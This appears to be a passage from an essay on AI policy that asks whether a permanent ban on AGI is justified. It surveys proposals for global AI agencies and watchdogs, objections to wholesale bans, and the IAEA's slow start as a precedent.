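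If future people count, extinction is a far greater loss, and waiting a century to reduce the risk may well be justified despite the lives lost to the delay. But never building superintelligence could also deprive future people of its benefits. Maas explains on Verfassungsblog that people concerned about the distant future have generally wanted advanced AI to arrive eventually, because aligned systems could bring great wealth and help prevent other catastrophes. Counting future generations therefore supports a longer pause much more clearly than a permanent ban. Justifying a permanent ban on these grounds would require showing that alignment is practically impossible, or that any procedure for lifting the ban would be too dangerous.

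### Where a full AGI ban appears in policy research

The Institute for Law & AI's surveys show that a permanent ban had received little attention by late 2023. Maas's review of work on advanced AI has nearly 800 notes and covers topics from forecasting to competition law. The institute's list of policy proposals gives permanent moratoria on "(certain forms of)" advanced AI one line and one note, and does not compare the proposals' merits.

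*International AI Institutions*, the companion survey by Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI, includes proposals that explicitly address AGI. Alexey Turchin and others suggested a UN-backed agency for controlling AI that would be "functionally equivalent to a world government". Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a global watchdog with authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build AGI. They also proposed a treaty under which a UN agency would develop AGI for humanitarian purposes, so the watchdog would probably block private or national projects while the UN project went ahead.

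The survey also reports that Kaushik and Korda object to a "wholesale ban" on dangerous AI, comparing indiscriminate regulation of AI to "regulating the concept of nuclear fission itself". This is a good argument against banning AI in general, but a weaker one against banning AGI, which would leave most AI legal. Governments similarly don't forbid fission, though nearly all of them have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

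Other critics in the survey doubt that a new agency could act in time. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but it adopted its first safeguards document only in 1961, took its leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons after the 1968 treaty, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997. An AI agency that took 40 years to become effective would be far too late for most of the timelines in the Convergence comparison.

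Policy institutes have also studied parts of the problem. The RAND paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues covers verification, and Alaga and Schuett's paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI covers pauses triggered by a dangerous discovery. The Institute for Law & AI's commentary on a deal with China covers self-improving AI. All three could help a government design a restriction, but none assesses a permanent ban on AGI.

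Most of the detailed texts that would forbid AGI or superintelligence come from people at ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute who already want to stop it. These people can draft carefully and argue well, but they had little reason to look for cases in which a ban would be the wrong choice. SammyDMartin and colleagues did look for such cases, but only for a temporary moratorium. Doing the same for a full AGI ban would require weighing the catastrophes it might prevent against the medical and economic benefits it would give up, and estimating how likely the ban is to fail eventually.
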